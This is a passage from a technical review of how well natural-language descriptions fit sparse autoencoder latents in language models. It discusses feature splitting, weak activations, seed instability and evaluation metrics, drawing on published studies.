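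The two SAEs also differ in how often their latents activate. According to the file names that Puri and colleagues list, an average of 71 latents are active per token in the 16K SAE and 114 in the 65K SAE. The average latent is therefore active on about one token in 230 in the smaller SAE and one in 575 in the larger. Rarer activation can lower clarity even if the descriptions are just as good. In the earlier example, a latent passes on a normally distributed signal above a threshold. If we set the threshold to match each of these frequencies in 25-token sentences, treating tokens as independent, a description that scores 0.57 at the lower threshold scores about 0.45 at the higher one, although the signal in the written texts is the same.

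That happens to be close to the 0.46 that FADE measured, but the calculation uses averages, and latents vary greatly in how often they activate. Splitting would make latents rarer, but so would adding latents for rare concepts that the smaller SAE didn't represent at all, so the fall in clarity alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

### Tests that favour wider SAEs

In other tests, wider SAEs scored better. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs with 4K, 16K and 65K latents, and automated interpretability scores generally rose with width for every design. Scores also rose with width in the Gemma Scope SAEs, up to 1 million latents. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, latents from the 131K SAE scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than those from the 16K SAE.

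These are recognition tests. Karvonen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe a latent and then judge which of 14 text sequences activate it. Ten of the sequences were random, two contained the latent's strongest activations, and two came from a sample weighted towards strong activations. The description "San Francisco" would score well on this test even if the latent responds to only one aspect of the city, just as "the word 'round'" scored well at detection. A narrower latent may even score higher, because its activating texts have more in common and are easier to recognise. Recognition scores can therefore rise even as descriptions become increasingly too broad for their latents.

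This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because responsiveness also relies on existing text, yet it fell as width increased. The missing line breaks may explain part of that drop. FADE also takes most of its test sentences from weaker activation bands, whereas half of the activating sequences in *SAEBench* are those that activate the latent most strongly.

Research on images shows a similar split between measures. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied SAEs for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They matched latents to attributes that people had labelled in images, such as a bird's striped belly. One attribute could match a group of latents, because splitting might leave one latent for the stripes and another for the belly. They then used pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute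 and checked whether the matched latents switched on when that attribute was added and off when it was removed.

SAEs with more latents relative to the size of the model's own representation matched the labels in existing data better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes. SAEs of moderate size offered the best balance. A larger SAE has more latents that could match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues also report scores relative to an untrained SAE. They didn't score any written descriptions, so their results can't show that narrow latents are harder to describe.

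### Whether Matryoshka SAEs help

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to preserve general latents. The method trains several nested SAEs at once, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The smallest uses only the first group of latents, and each larger one adds more, up to the full width. Each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), this encourages early latents to represent general features and later ones to specialise.

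The nesting penalizes absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the first group can't reconstruct the spelling direction, and its error rises. The later latent can't reduce that error because it isn't used in the first group's reconstruction. This penalty doesn't apply when both latents are in the same group.

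Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight tests, including absorption, when the number of active latents per token was in the usual range. As the SAEs grew, absorption worsened only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs and more clearly in the other designs. Automated interpretability was not one of the five tests, so the results show no clear advantage for descriptions. However, that test is lenient towards broad descriptions, so it could miss an improvement that a generation test would detect.

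Any improvement in average clarity may be small, because a wide Matryoshka SAE still contains many specialised latents. If the first group has 2,000 of 65,000 latents, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 30 from that group. Scoring each group separately would show whether the general latents are easier to describe, even if the overall average hardly changes.

### Linking split latents to low clarity

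Nobody has yet shown that the latents with low clarity are the ones that result from splitting. The evidence for splitting comes from comparing SAEs of different widths, whereas clarity was measured on random latents. Puri and colleagues did not check whether latent 653, for example, has a more general "make" latent as a counterpart in a smaller SAE. Clarity falls as SAEs get wider, and so does sensitivity, the share of new texts resembling a latent's activating examples that also activate it. Both trends are consistent with splitting, but they are averages over many latents and could have other causes.

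Researchers could test the link between splitting and low clarity with the two Gemma Scope SAEs that Puri and colleagues used. For each latent in the 65K SAE, they could look for a latent in the 16K SAE that has a similar direction and activates on the same texts and others. Latents with such a counterpart probably came from a split, and those without one probably represent something new. If splitting is the main cause of low clarity, the split latents should have lower clarity scores than new latents that activate equally often.

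If the texts written about "make" activate other latents for that word but not latent 653, the description fits the whole family of latents and is too broad for this one. If they activate none of these latents, the description is probably wrong in some other way.

A narrower SAE would help test whether narrow concepts are the reason latents have lower clarity than neurons at layer 20. If they are, a 4K SAE should score higher than the 16K one and might match the neurons. Karvonen and colleagues have released 4K SAEs for layer 12 of the same model. The neurons did worst at that layer, so a fair test would compare all three widths with the neurons there.

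## Weak activations and what they mean

Weak activations can make a latent's description too narrow, whereas narrow concepts tend to make it too broad. An explainer usually works from the texts that activate a unit most strongly, but most of a latent's non-zero activations are far below its maximum and may follow a different pattern. If they do, the description fits the examples it came from but not the weaker activations.

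Suppose a latent activates on 1,000 texts in a corpus. The 100 texts with the strongest activations are all about lighthouses, as are 300 of the other 900. The remaining 600 are about other towers, coastlines and warning lights. An explainer given only the strongest examples will write "lighthouses", which fits all of those examples but misses two thirds of the other texts. If a detection test also uses only the strongest examples, the description will score nearly perfectly. If the test instead takes ten texts from each tenth of the latent's activations, a judge using the description will identify only about 40 of those 100 texts as activating. Even if the judge correctly rejects 100 texts on which the latent doesn't activate, its accuracy will be only about 0.70.

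A description that scores poorly on weak examples may leave out a pattern they share, or the examples may have little in common. Telling these cases apart requires a test that doesn't use descriptions.

### Spotting the odd text out

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used such a test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The judge sees five 32-token texts, four that activate the latent and one intruder that does not, and has to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. All four activating texts come from the same decile of the latent's activations, so accuracy can be compared across activation strengths. Markers surround the tokens that activate the latent. In the intruder, they surround a similar number of random tokens so that they don't give it away.

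The latents came from four SAEs, each trained on the MLP output at a different layer of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. At every token, each SAE keeps only the 32 most active latents. The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents, usually with 10 to 20 sets of texts per latent.

The judges found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses. If a judge either recognises the pattern or picks one of the five texts at random, an accuracy of $a$ means that the judge recognised the pattern in $(a-0.2)/0.8$ of cases, which is about 56% overall and 73% in the highest deciles.

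Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although its scores were mostly lower. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom one, but it was well above chance even in the bottom decile. Accuracy on the clearest latents stayed above 75% in the low deciles, while accuracy on the others fell more sharply.

The judge never saw a description, so an incomplete one can't have caused this decline. The weakly activating texts must have less in common, or what they share must be harder to see. The decline might be steeper in other SAEs, because keeping only 32 latents per token already removed some of the weakest activations here.

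### When the intruder also activates the latent

In a second experiment, Paulo and Belrose tested whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five texts activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different activation decile than the other four.

If a latent is monosemantic and binary, so that it only marks whether one concept is present, its strength carries no further information. Texts from different deciles should look alike, and accuracy at spotting the intruder should stay near 20%. If a latent instead tracks the degree of one concept, such as how angry a sentence is, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. Accuracy should also be similar whether the intruder is a strong text among weak ones or a weak text among strong ones.

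Neither prediction held. When four texts came from the top activation decile and the intruder from the bottom one, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When the intruder activated the latent strongly and the other four texts did so weakly, the model found it only about 13% of the time, which is below chance. Accuracy was essentially never above chance when the four texts came from a low decile.

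Llama's 51% accuracy is evidence against latents being both binary and monosemantic, because nothing would distinguish the intruder if they were. But it is an average, so it doesn't directly show how many latents change meaning. If Llama always found the intruder for latents that change meaning, only 39% of latents would have to change to produce that average. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic, since even people looking for a silent intruder reached only 78% in the highest deciles. If 78% is the ceiling, at least 53% of latents must change meaning, which fits Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that most latents are not both binary and monosemantic.

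The asymmetry is evidence against treating activation strength as a simple scale of degree. Four strong texts probably make the pattern obvious, so that a weak one stands out, while four weak texts reveal too little of it. If the weak texts had nothing to do with the strong one, Llama should have picked the strong one about as often as any other, but it did so only 13% of the time. It may have picked the strong text so rarely because that text was the clearest example of something the weak texts partly share. If so, weak activations keep some of the latent's main pattern.

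### What the weakly activating texts contain

Templeton and colleagues chose four individual latents with straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations of each on the researchers' 0-to-3 scale. It judged the texts with strong activations highly consistent with the description, but its ratings fell as the activations weakened.

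The weak activations were often on things related to what activated the latent strongly. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges elsewhere. The transport latent, which responds strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons why descriptions fit weak activations less well. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the latent may respond fully to central examples and partly to related ones. In both cases, a better description could cover the weak activations. But if the SAE separated two features badly, or if other features interfere, some weak activations would fit no sensible description. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way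 that shows mainly at low strengths. The ratings don't distinguish between these reasons, and four latents chosen for their simplicity are weak evidence of how steep the decline usually is.

### Neurons show a similar decline

An appendix to *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports the same trend for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Kopf and colleagues ranked text excerpts by a neuron's average activation, split them into quarters and wrote new descriptions from each quarter. The last row of the table shows their control, which used descriptions of other neurons.

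| Source of the descriptions | Best AUC of the five | Average AUC of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of excerpts | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Second quarter | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Descriptions from the bottom quarter were hardly better than descriptions of other neurons. However, the test itself causes some of the decline, because a correct description of the texts that activate a neuron least should produce weak activations and an AUC below 0.5. The low scores therefore can't show whether those texts lack a pattern.

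The top quarter probably ties with the top 1% because Gemini receives only the most active excerpts in each cluster, and most of these are strong even when the pool is larger.

Kopf and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis for latents. Dividing all texts into quarters by activation would be of little use for a latent that rarely activates, because the latent wouldn't activate on any text in the lower three quarters.

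Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that different concepts occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range. Their "neurons" are single coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP neurons. Using texts labelled by category, such as business or sports news, they found that a coordinate's activations within each category roughly follow a normal distribution, with a different mean for each category. For one coordinate in a Llama model, texts about computer chips produced activations typical of the science and technology category. Near the top of that category's range, the texts mixed technology with business, as in a story about subscription plans for wireless internet.

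One experiment tested whether the ranges matter by trying to make Llama 3.2 3B unable to recognise one of 14 categories of encyclopaedia article. The 30% of coordinates that responded most to the category were set to zero, either always or only when their values lay within 2.5 standard deviations of the category's mean. Both methods reduced accuracy on the target category by 0.99. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 0.91 when the coordinates were always set to zero and by 0.66 when they were set to zero only within that range.

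The narrower intervention did less harm, but 0.66 is still a large loss. If two categories have equally spread activations and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one contains 93% of the other's activations. That share falls to half only when the means are 2.5 standard deviations apart. The result is therefore consistent with substantial overlap between categories, although Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as limited.

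The method gave similar results on Gemma Scope latents. In the 16K SAE, always zeroing the selected latents lowered accuracy on the other categories by 0.17, while zeroing them only when their activations fell in the range lowered it by 0.14. In the 65K SAE, the losses were 0.18 and 0.10. Evidently, different activation strengths can matter in different ways for latents too.

Some neurons in image models respond to unrelated concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), by Mu and Andreas, found that 31% do so at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined 128 neurons over their whole activation range and put the share at about 85%. Some increase was to be expected, because looking at more of the range gives more chances to find an unrelated concept.

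### Noise or information

If weak activations are mostly noise, an SAE can drop them. Templeton and colleagues lean towards this view for the weakest activations. They observed that rounding small activations to zero can make latents more specific without greatly increasing reconstruction error, and they note that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

Several later SAE designs include a cutoff. A JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents per token, and a Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports little difference between the three in human ratings or simulation scores. How an SAE removes weak activations may therefore matter little, but the comparison doesn't include a plain ReLU SAE, so it can't show how much removing them helps.

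Some evidence also suggests that activation strength can be unimportant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The researchers restricted each activation in a circuit to two possible values, and the circuit could often still do its task, though the results were noisy. According to the paper, a full account of a latent has to explain how strongly it activates or show that the strength is irrelevant. The test was on parts of unusual transformers, so it doesn't settle the question for latents.

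One reason to think weak activations carry information is that there are so many of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. They described neurons in image models, and often couldn't predict from the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly which inputs would activate it more weakly. This needn't contradict Templeton and colleagues, because each weak activation can have a small effect while thousands of them together have a large one.

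*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested most directly the view that weak activations are noise, by training SAEs and transcoders whose latents can only be 0 or 1. They wanted to avoid latents like one in an ordinary transcoder for SmolLM2 135M. In the top seven deciles of its activation strength, this latent activates inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code, but in the lower deciles it activates in many contexts unrelated to code.

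Binary latents in this model had average fuzzing scores at least as good as those of ordinary latents. But the model predicted text less well when the binary transcoder replaced the MLP. Some binary latents were also active on a very large share of tokens, one of them on more than half, with no recognisable pattern. No latent in the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent's score by how often it activates, the binary latents often did worse than the ordinary ones.

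They suspect that the information in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. If so, at least some of it was useful for reconstruction and not noise. Very frequent latents may be hard to interpret in other models too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applied the intruder test to a model of molecular structure, found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency group.

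In a larger model, SmolLM2 1.7B, binary latents instead scored higher even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.67 on detection. This was a single training run, but it leaves open whether the unclear information always reappears elsewhere. The higher scores also don't mean that the discarded information was unimportant.

### Whether weak activations explain the gap

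Neurons have the same problem with weak activations, so these can explain the gap between latents and neurons only if they are less coherent or more common in latents. Nobody seems to have tested this by scoring descriptions of neurons and SAE latents from the same model at each activation strength. Paulo and Belrose tested no neurons, and Templeton and colleagues compared random neurons and latents but didn't split the results by activation strength.

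The closest measurement, by Shabalin and Piotrowski, suggests that weak activations are a bigger problem for neurons than for latents. When they used excerpts from the whole activation range instead of only the ten strongest, neurons fell behind transcoder latents. Weak activations are also more common in neurons if every non-zero value counts, because a neuron is almost never exactly zero. In detection tests by Paulo and colleagues, latents still did much better than neurons, even though every tenth of the activation range had equal weight.

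Weak activations also do little to explain why latents score lower than neurons on clarity in FADE, because they mainly lower recognition scores, on which latents already beat neurons. A description that is too narrow hardly lowers a latent's clarity score, so the 600 texts that "lighthouses" misses would have little effect on it. Puri and colleagues attribute many low clarity scores to descriptions that are too broad.

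PRISM's AUC is a possible exception, because weak activations scattered through its long comparison texts may explain some of the latents' low scores.

A description can be too broad even when a latent has no weak activations to miss. One of the binary latents responds to words about searching, and its description, which begins "The verb 'search' or its variants", had perfect fuzzing and detection scores. When Quirke and colleagues read the activating texts closely, they found several such words on which the latent did not activate, including a "Search" in a list of book titles. The scores did not reflect this because the comparison texts were random.

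## Whether a learned direction has a definite meaning

The binary latent for words about searching did not activate on "Search" in a list of book titles. The latent may follow a rule that its description leaves out, for example that someone has to be doing the searching, in which case a better description would solve the problem. Or there may be no short description that fits, because the latent picks up some uses of these words and misses others without following any rule that a person could state in a phrase.

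Neurons can also be impossible to describe briefly, but the model computes with a neuron's activations even when they follow no tidy pattern. Which texts activate a latent may be an accident of the SAE's training. A low clarity score can't be used to distinguish a bad description from a bad latent, because in both cases the score drops when a text written to match the description doesn't activate the latent.

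### New texts written without a description

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two cases by testing latents without using descriptions. They searched 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate a latent and kept only the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 of these snippets with the activating tokens marked. Ten had the strongest activations, and five came from a sample weighted towards strong ones. The model then wrote ten new texts with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activated it.

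For the invented latent that responds to rounds of drinks, the writer would see "she bought a <<round>> for the whole table" and produce more sentences like it, even if nobody had accurately described what they share. In effect, sensitivity is the score that a perfect description would get.

The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Most latents had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts written to resemble their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. A recognition test can't detect these failures because it takes its activating texts from those the latent already responds to. The correlation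 between sensitivity and interpretability scores was only 0.24.

Low sensitivity could also mean that the writer misunderstood the examples. To check this, human raters compared 102 texts with real examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 written texts that failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for other latents as weakly related or unrelated. The failed texts were clearly on topic, although the samples are too small to rule out a true gap of 20 percentage points between the first two groups. Raters can also overlook a subtle condition that determines exactly when a latent activates, so some of these latents may follow a definite rule that people can't see.

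Eight latents with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of zero. The writer's texts may have caused three of these zeros, because they began with the words meant to activate the latent and so gave it no earlier context to respond to.

Average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. In Gemma Scope, it was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65K latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with 1 million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents activate. It also appeared in all seven SAE designs in the *SAEBench* collection, including Matryoshka SAEs. Feature absorption is one known cause of missed texts, but the test doesn't show how many misses it causes.

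These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent with fewer than 15 activating texts in the 2 million tokens, and any latent that failed to activate on more than a tenth of its own shortened examples. These rules removed 51% of latents at width 65K and 79% at 1 million. The second rule is reasonable because a latent that depends on words further back would look insensitive when it merely lacks context. But it may also remove latents with arbitrary boundaries. In 112 SAEs from *SAEBench*, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the second rule and 0.98 after it, so the excluded latents, 36% of the total, must have averaged about 0.55.

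A preliminary experiment suggests that the descriptions are also a cause. When Tian and colleagues added an automated description to the examples in the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the latent, though the paper gives no figures. The latents hadn't changed, so they can't explain the drop. After reading samples, the researchers believe the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. Puri and colleagues explain low clarity the same way.

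### How much insensitivity could lower clarity

A rough calculation can divide the blame. Let $g$ be the share of texts written from a description that really belong to the latent's pattern, and let $s$ be the latent's sensitivity. If the latent seldom activates outside its pattern, then

$$\text{clarity}\approx g\,s$$

Even a perfect description, with $g=1$, can't raise clarity above $s$. The 65K latents that Puri and colleagues tested had an average clarity of 0.46, 0.54 short of a perfect score. If their sensitivity was 0.93, as for the filtered Gemma Scope latents of that width, insensitivity accounts for 0.07 of the shortfall. If it was 0.83, the unfiltered average for *SAEBench* latents of that width on the same model, insensitivity accounts for 0.17, a little under a third. That makes $g$ 0.49 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so imprecise descriptions would be the larger problem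 in both.

The same reasoning applies to width. On Gemma-2-2b, unfiltered sensitivity in the *SAEBench* collection fell from 0.88 at a width of 16K to 0.83 at 65K. That drop alone would lower a clarity of 0.57 to about 0.54, but FADE measured 0.46.

The calculation combines averages from different layers and different SAEs, so it can only suggest orders of magnitude. It also doesn't explain why latents score lower than neurons, because Tian and colleagues didn't test neurons. They suggest trying the method on neurons with a threshold, which would make the comparison possible.

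### Different seeds, different latents

If latents were fixed objects inside the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

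Two SAEs with 32K latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131K latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Wider SAEs agreed less, and longer training increased the agreement.

These were TopK SAEs, and SAE design makes a large difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16K latents on GPT-2 and estimated the chance that another run would contain a latent similar to a given one. The average was 0.75. The paper calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

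| SAE design | Active latents per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |

Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU design, so its latents may be more stable than the 30% and 42% figures suggest, although stability also depends on the model and the SAE's width.

Unstable latents tend to be minor ones. In the main TopK setup, they activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable latents. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Substrings are mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable latents, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. An unstable latent can evidently have a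 trigger that is easy to name, such as a word fragment.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same region of activation space, in the same way that north and east axes cover the same map as north-east and north-west axes. To test whether this could produce instability, they created artificial data with 100 features, 20 of them crowded into two dimensions. SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run, but a latent from the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

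### No single correct list

Changing an SAE's width also changes its latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any width yields a canonical set of latents, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE half that size. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they supplied information that it lacked. "Make sure" describes its latent well, so a latent for a narrow use of a common word can be easy to describe.

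To see whether latents have simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It used about four parts per latent and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts of the Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the latent's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

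A latent that has parts can still have a clear description, such as "Albert Einstein". The sparsity penalty that leaves an SAE without a general latent for "make" also combines concepts. In Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes, it favours nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" over six for the separate colours and shapes. "Blue square" is easy to describe, but the penalty could also combine a topic, a grammatical role and a position in the sentence, which no ordinary phrase describes.

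SAEs of the same width agreed much better in this study, with a close match for 94% of latents. That is far above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but this study's SAEs were mostly smaller and used ReLU, which is more stable.

### Good scores on random networks

Latents can have recognisable patterns even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They scored descriptions of 100 latents per SAE, mainly with fuzzing. In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of latents from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores stayed near chance in a control where every occurrence of a token received fresh random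 noise as its input vector.

Random models may do so well because they still receive the same vector each time a word occurs, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. One latent from an untrained model responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Latents from trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers, and some of these also had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that latents reflect something the model learned, because the score may come from the structure of the text. They don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

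Even a latent with an obvious trigger can get a poor description. In one random model, a latent activated on the word "small" in all three of its strongest examples. The explainer described it as responding to adjectives of size or to nouns whose size the text describes. The latent's likely meaning is very definite, but most texts written from that description probably wouldn't activate it.

Heap and colleagues show their scores only in plots, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give figures for a related test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b while holding some weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

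That result is less damaging than it looks. Two of the three types of restricted SAE limit only the decoder, so the encoder, which determines when a latent activates, learns freely. One of these two types also lets each decoder direction move away from its random start until its cosine similarity with that start falls to 0.8. The decoder direction can then have a component of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ along a learned direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 could easily represent a real concept.

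In a more troubling experiment from the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Most latents in the three weaker SAEs can't have corresponded to separate true features. If SAEs for language models behave the same way, many latents for rarer features may have no definite meaning to describe. But the artificial features occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text, so the failure rate may be different for language models.

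Other measures can show when training has contributed nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents collapsed on a random GPT-2, while detection scores could remain high. Klotz and colleagues scored how well latents matched labelled attributes in image experiments, and the scores dropped sharply when they replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations.

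### When a noun gains an adjective

Adding an adjective to a noun can turn off latents that were active on the noun alone, rather than only adding latents for the adjective, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns or noun phrases in sentences such as "This is a shovel". Typically between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active on the bare noun dropped out, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but models with up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly similar trends.

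Such losses could lower clarity, because a model that writes varied sentences about shovels will mention rusty and broken ones. However, the study doesn't show that the latents for "shovel" itself disappeared. A latent for nouns that directly follow "a", for example, should become inactive when an adjective comes between the two words. The lost latents also had slightly lower description scores than the remaining ones, which Bolik and colleagues treat as weak evidence that current descriptions capture them less well.

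In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer. Of these, around 80% had a value near zero on the noun before thresholding, and only a few had a clearly negative one. The adjective therefore seems to remove the latent's signal at that point without reversing it. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way.

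### Why a linear encoder misses some cases

An SAE's encoder computes every latent's value in one pass. Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best combination of latents for each input, which is slower but can be more accurate. The accuracy lost by using a learned encoder instead is called the amortisation gap.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that this gap can't be zero under the conditions in which superposition works. Suppose a model stores $N$ features in $M<N$ dimensions, with up to $K\ge 2$ features present at once. If $M$ is at least roughly $K\log(N/K)$, a search can recover the features exactly. A one-pass encoder can't, because the $N$ values it computes before thresholding all depend linearly on the same $M$ numbers and so can't vary independently.

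A latent can fail to activate on its own feature because other features interfere. Suppose its encoder weights contribute 1 when the latent's feature is present, −0.4 for feature B, and 0.35 each for features C and D. A text with the latent's feature and B totals 0.6, while a text with only C and D totals 0.7. Any threshold low enough for the latent to activate on the first text also makes it activate on the second. A threshold of 0.8 prevents this false positive, but the latent then doesn't activate on its feature when B is present, and an accurate description would have to mention that exception. Other weights might solve this case, but with more features than dimensions, the encoder can't remove the interference from all of them at once.

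An adjective could act like feature B in this example, but Bolik and colleagues argue that interference alone is unlikely to explain losses as large as those they found.

The theorem doesn't show how large the gap is in a real SAE. O'Neill and colleagues compared three methods on GPT-2, each with 16,896 latents. GPT-4o described 500 random latents from each method, then used the descriptions to predict which other examples activated those latents. Its predictions had a median F1 score of 0.83 for latents with a more powerful encoder, an MLP with one hidden layer, and about 0.6 for those from the ordinary SAE.

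If the amortisation gap were the whole reason, sparse coding should have done at least as well as the MLP encoder, but its median was also about 0.6. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained sparse coding poorly, and they don't explain the MLP encoder's advantage over the SAE. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of encoder affects how easily people or models can describe the latents, but it doesn't establish that the missed cases made the SAE's latents harder to describe.

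### Patterns that examples convey better than words

A latent can have a definite pattern that nobody can express in a short phrase. In the filtered sample at width 65K, when GPT-4.1 mini was given only examples, more than nine in ten of the new texts it wrote activated the latent, on average. The examples must therefore have contained a pattern clear enough to reproduce. People in the intruder task also recognised what texts had in common without reading a description. A researcher may therefore learn more about a latent from 15 examples than from a phrase, but someone still has to read the examples, which is impractical for millions of latents.

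A latent that appears under only one seed may still have a definite meaning. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a latent responds to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal documents, and its description scored 0.91 for detection. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27. That latent's description, about punctuation and short connecting words, scored 0.46. Latents shared by more SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well.

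Training the language model again from another seed would also produce different neurons, but accurate descriptions of the original neurons would still be true. Seed dependence is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that latents are the units the model itself computes with than to the idea that they can be described accurately.

Unstable latents could still be harder to describe than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found lower detection scores for unstable latents, but detection scoring does little to penalize broad descriptions. Comparing clarity between stable and unstable latents that activate equally often would show whether seed dependence is related to the low scores in FADE.

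## What better description methods change

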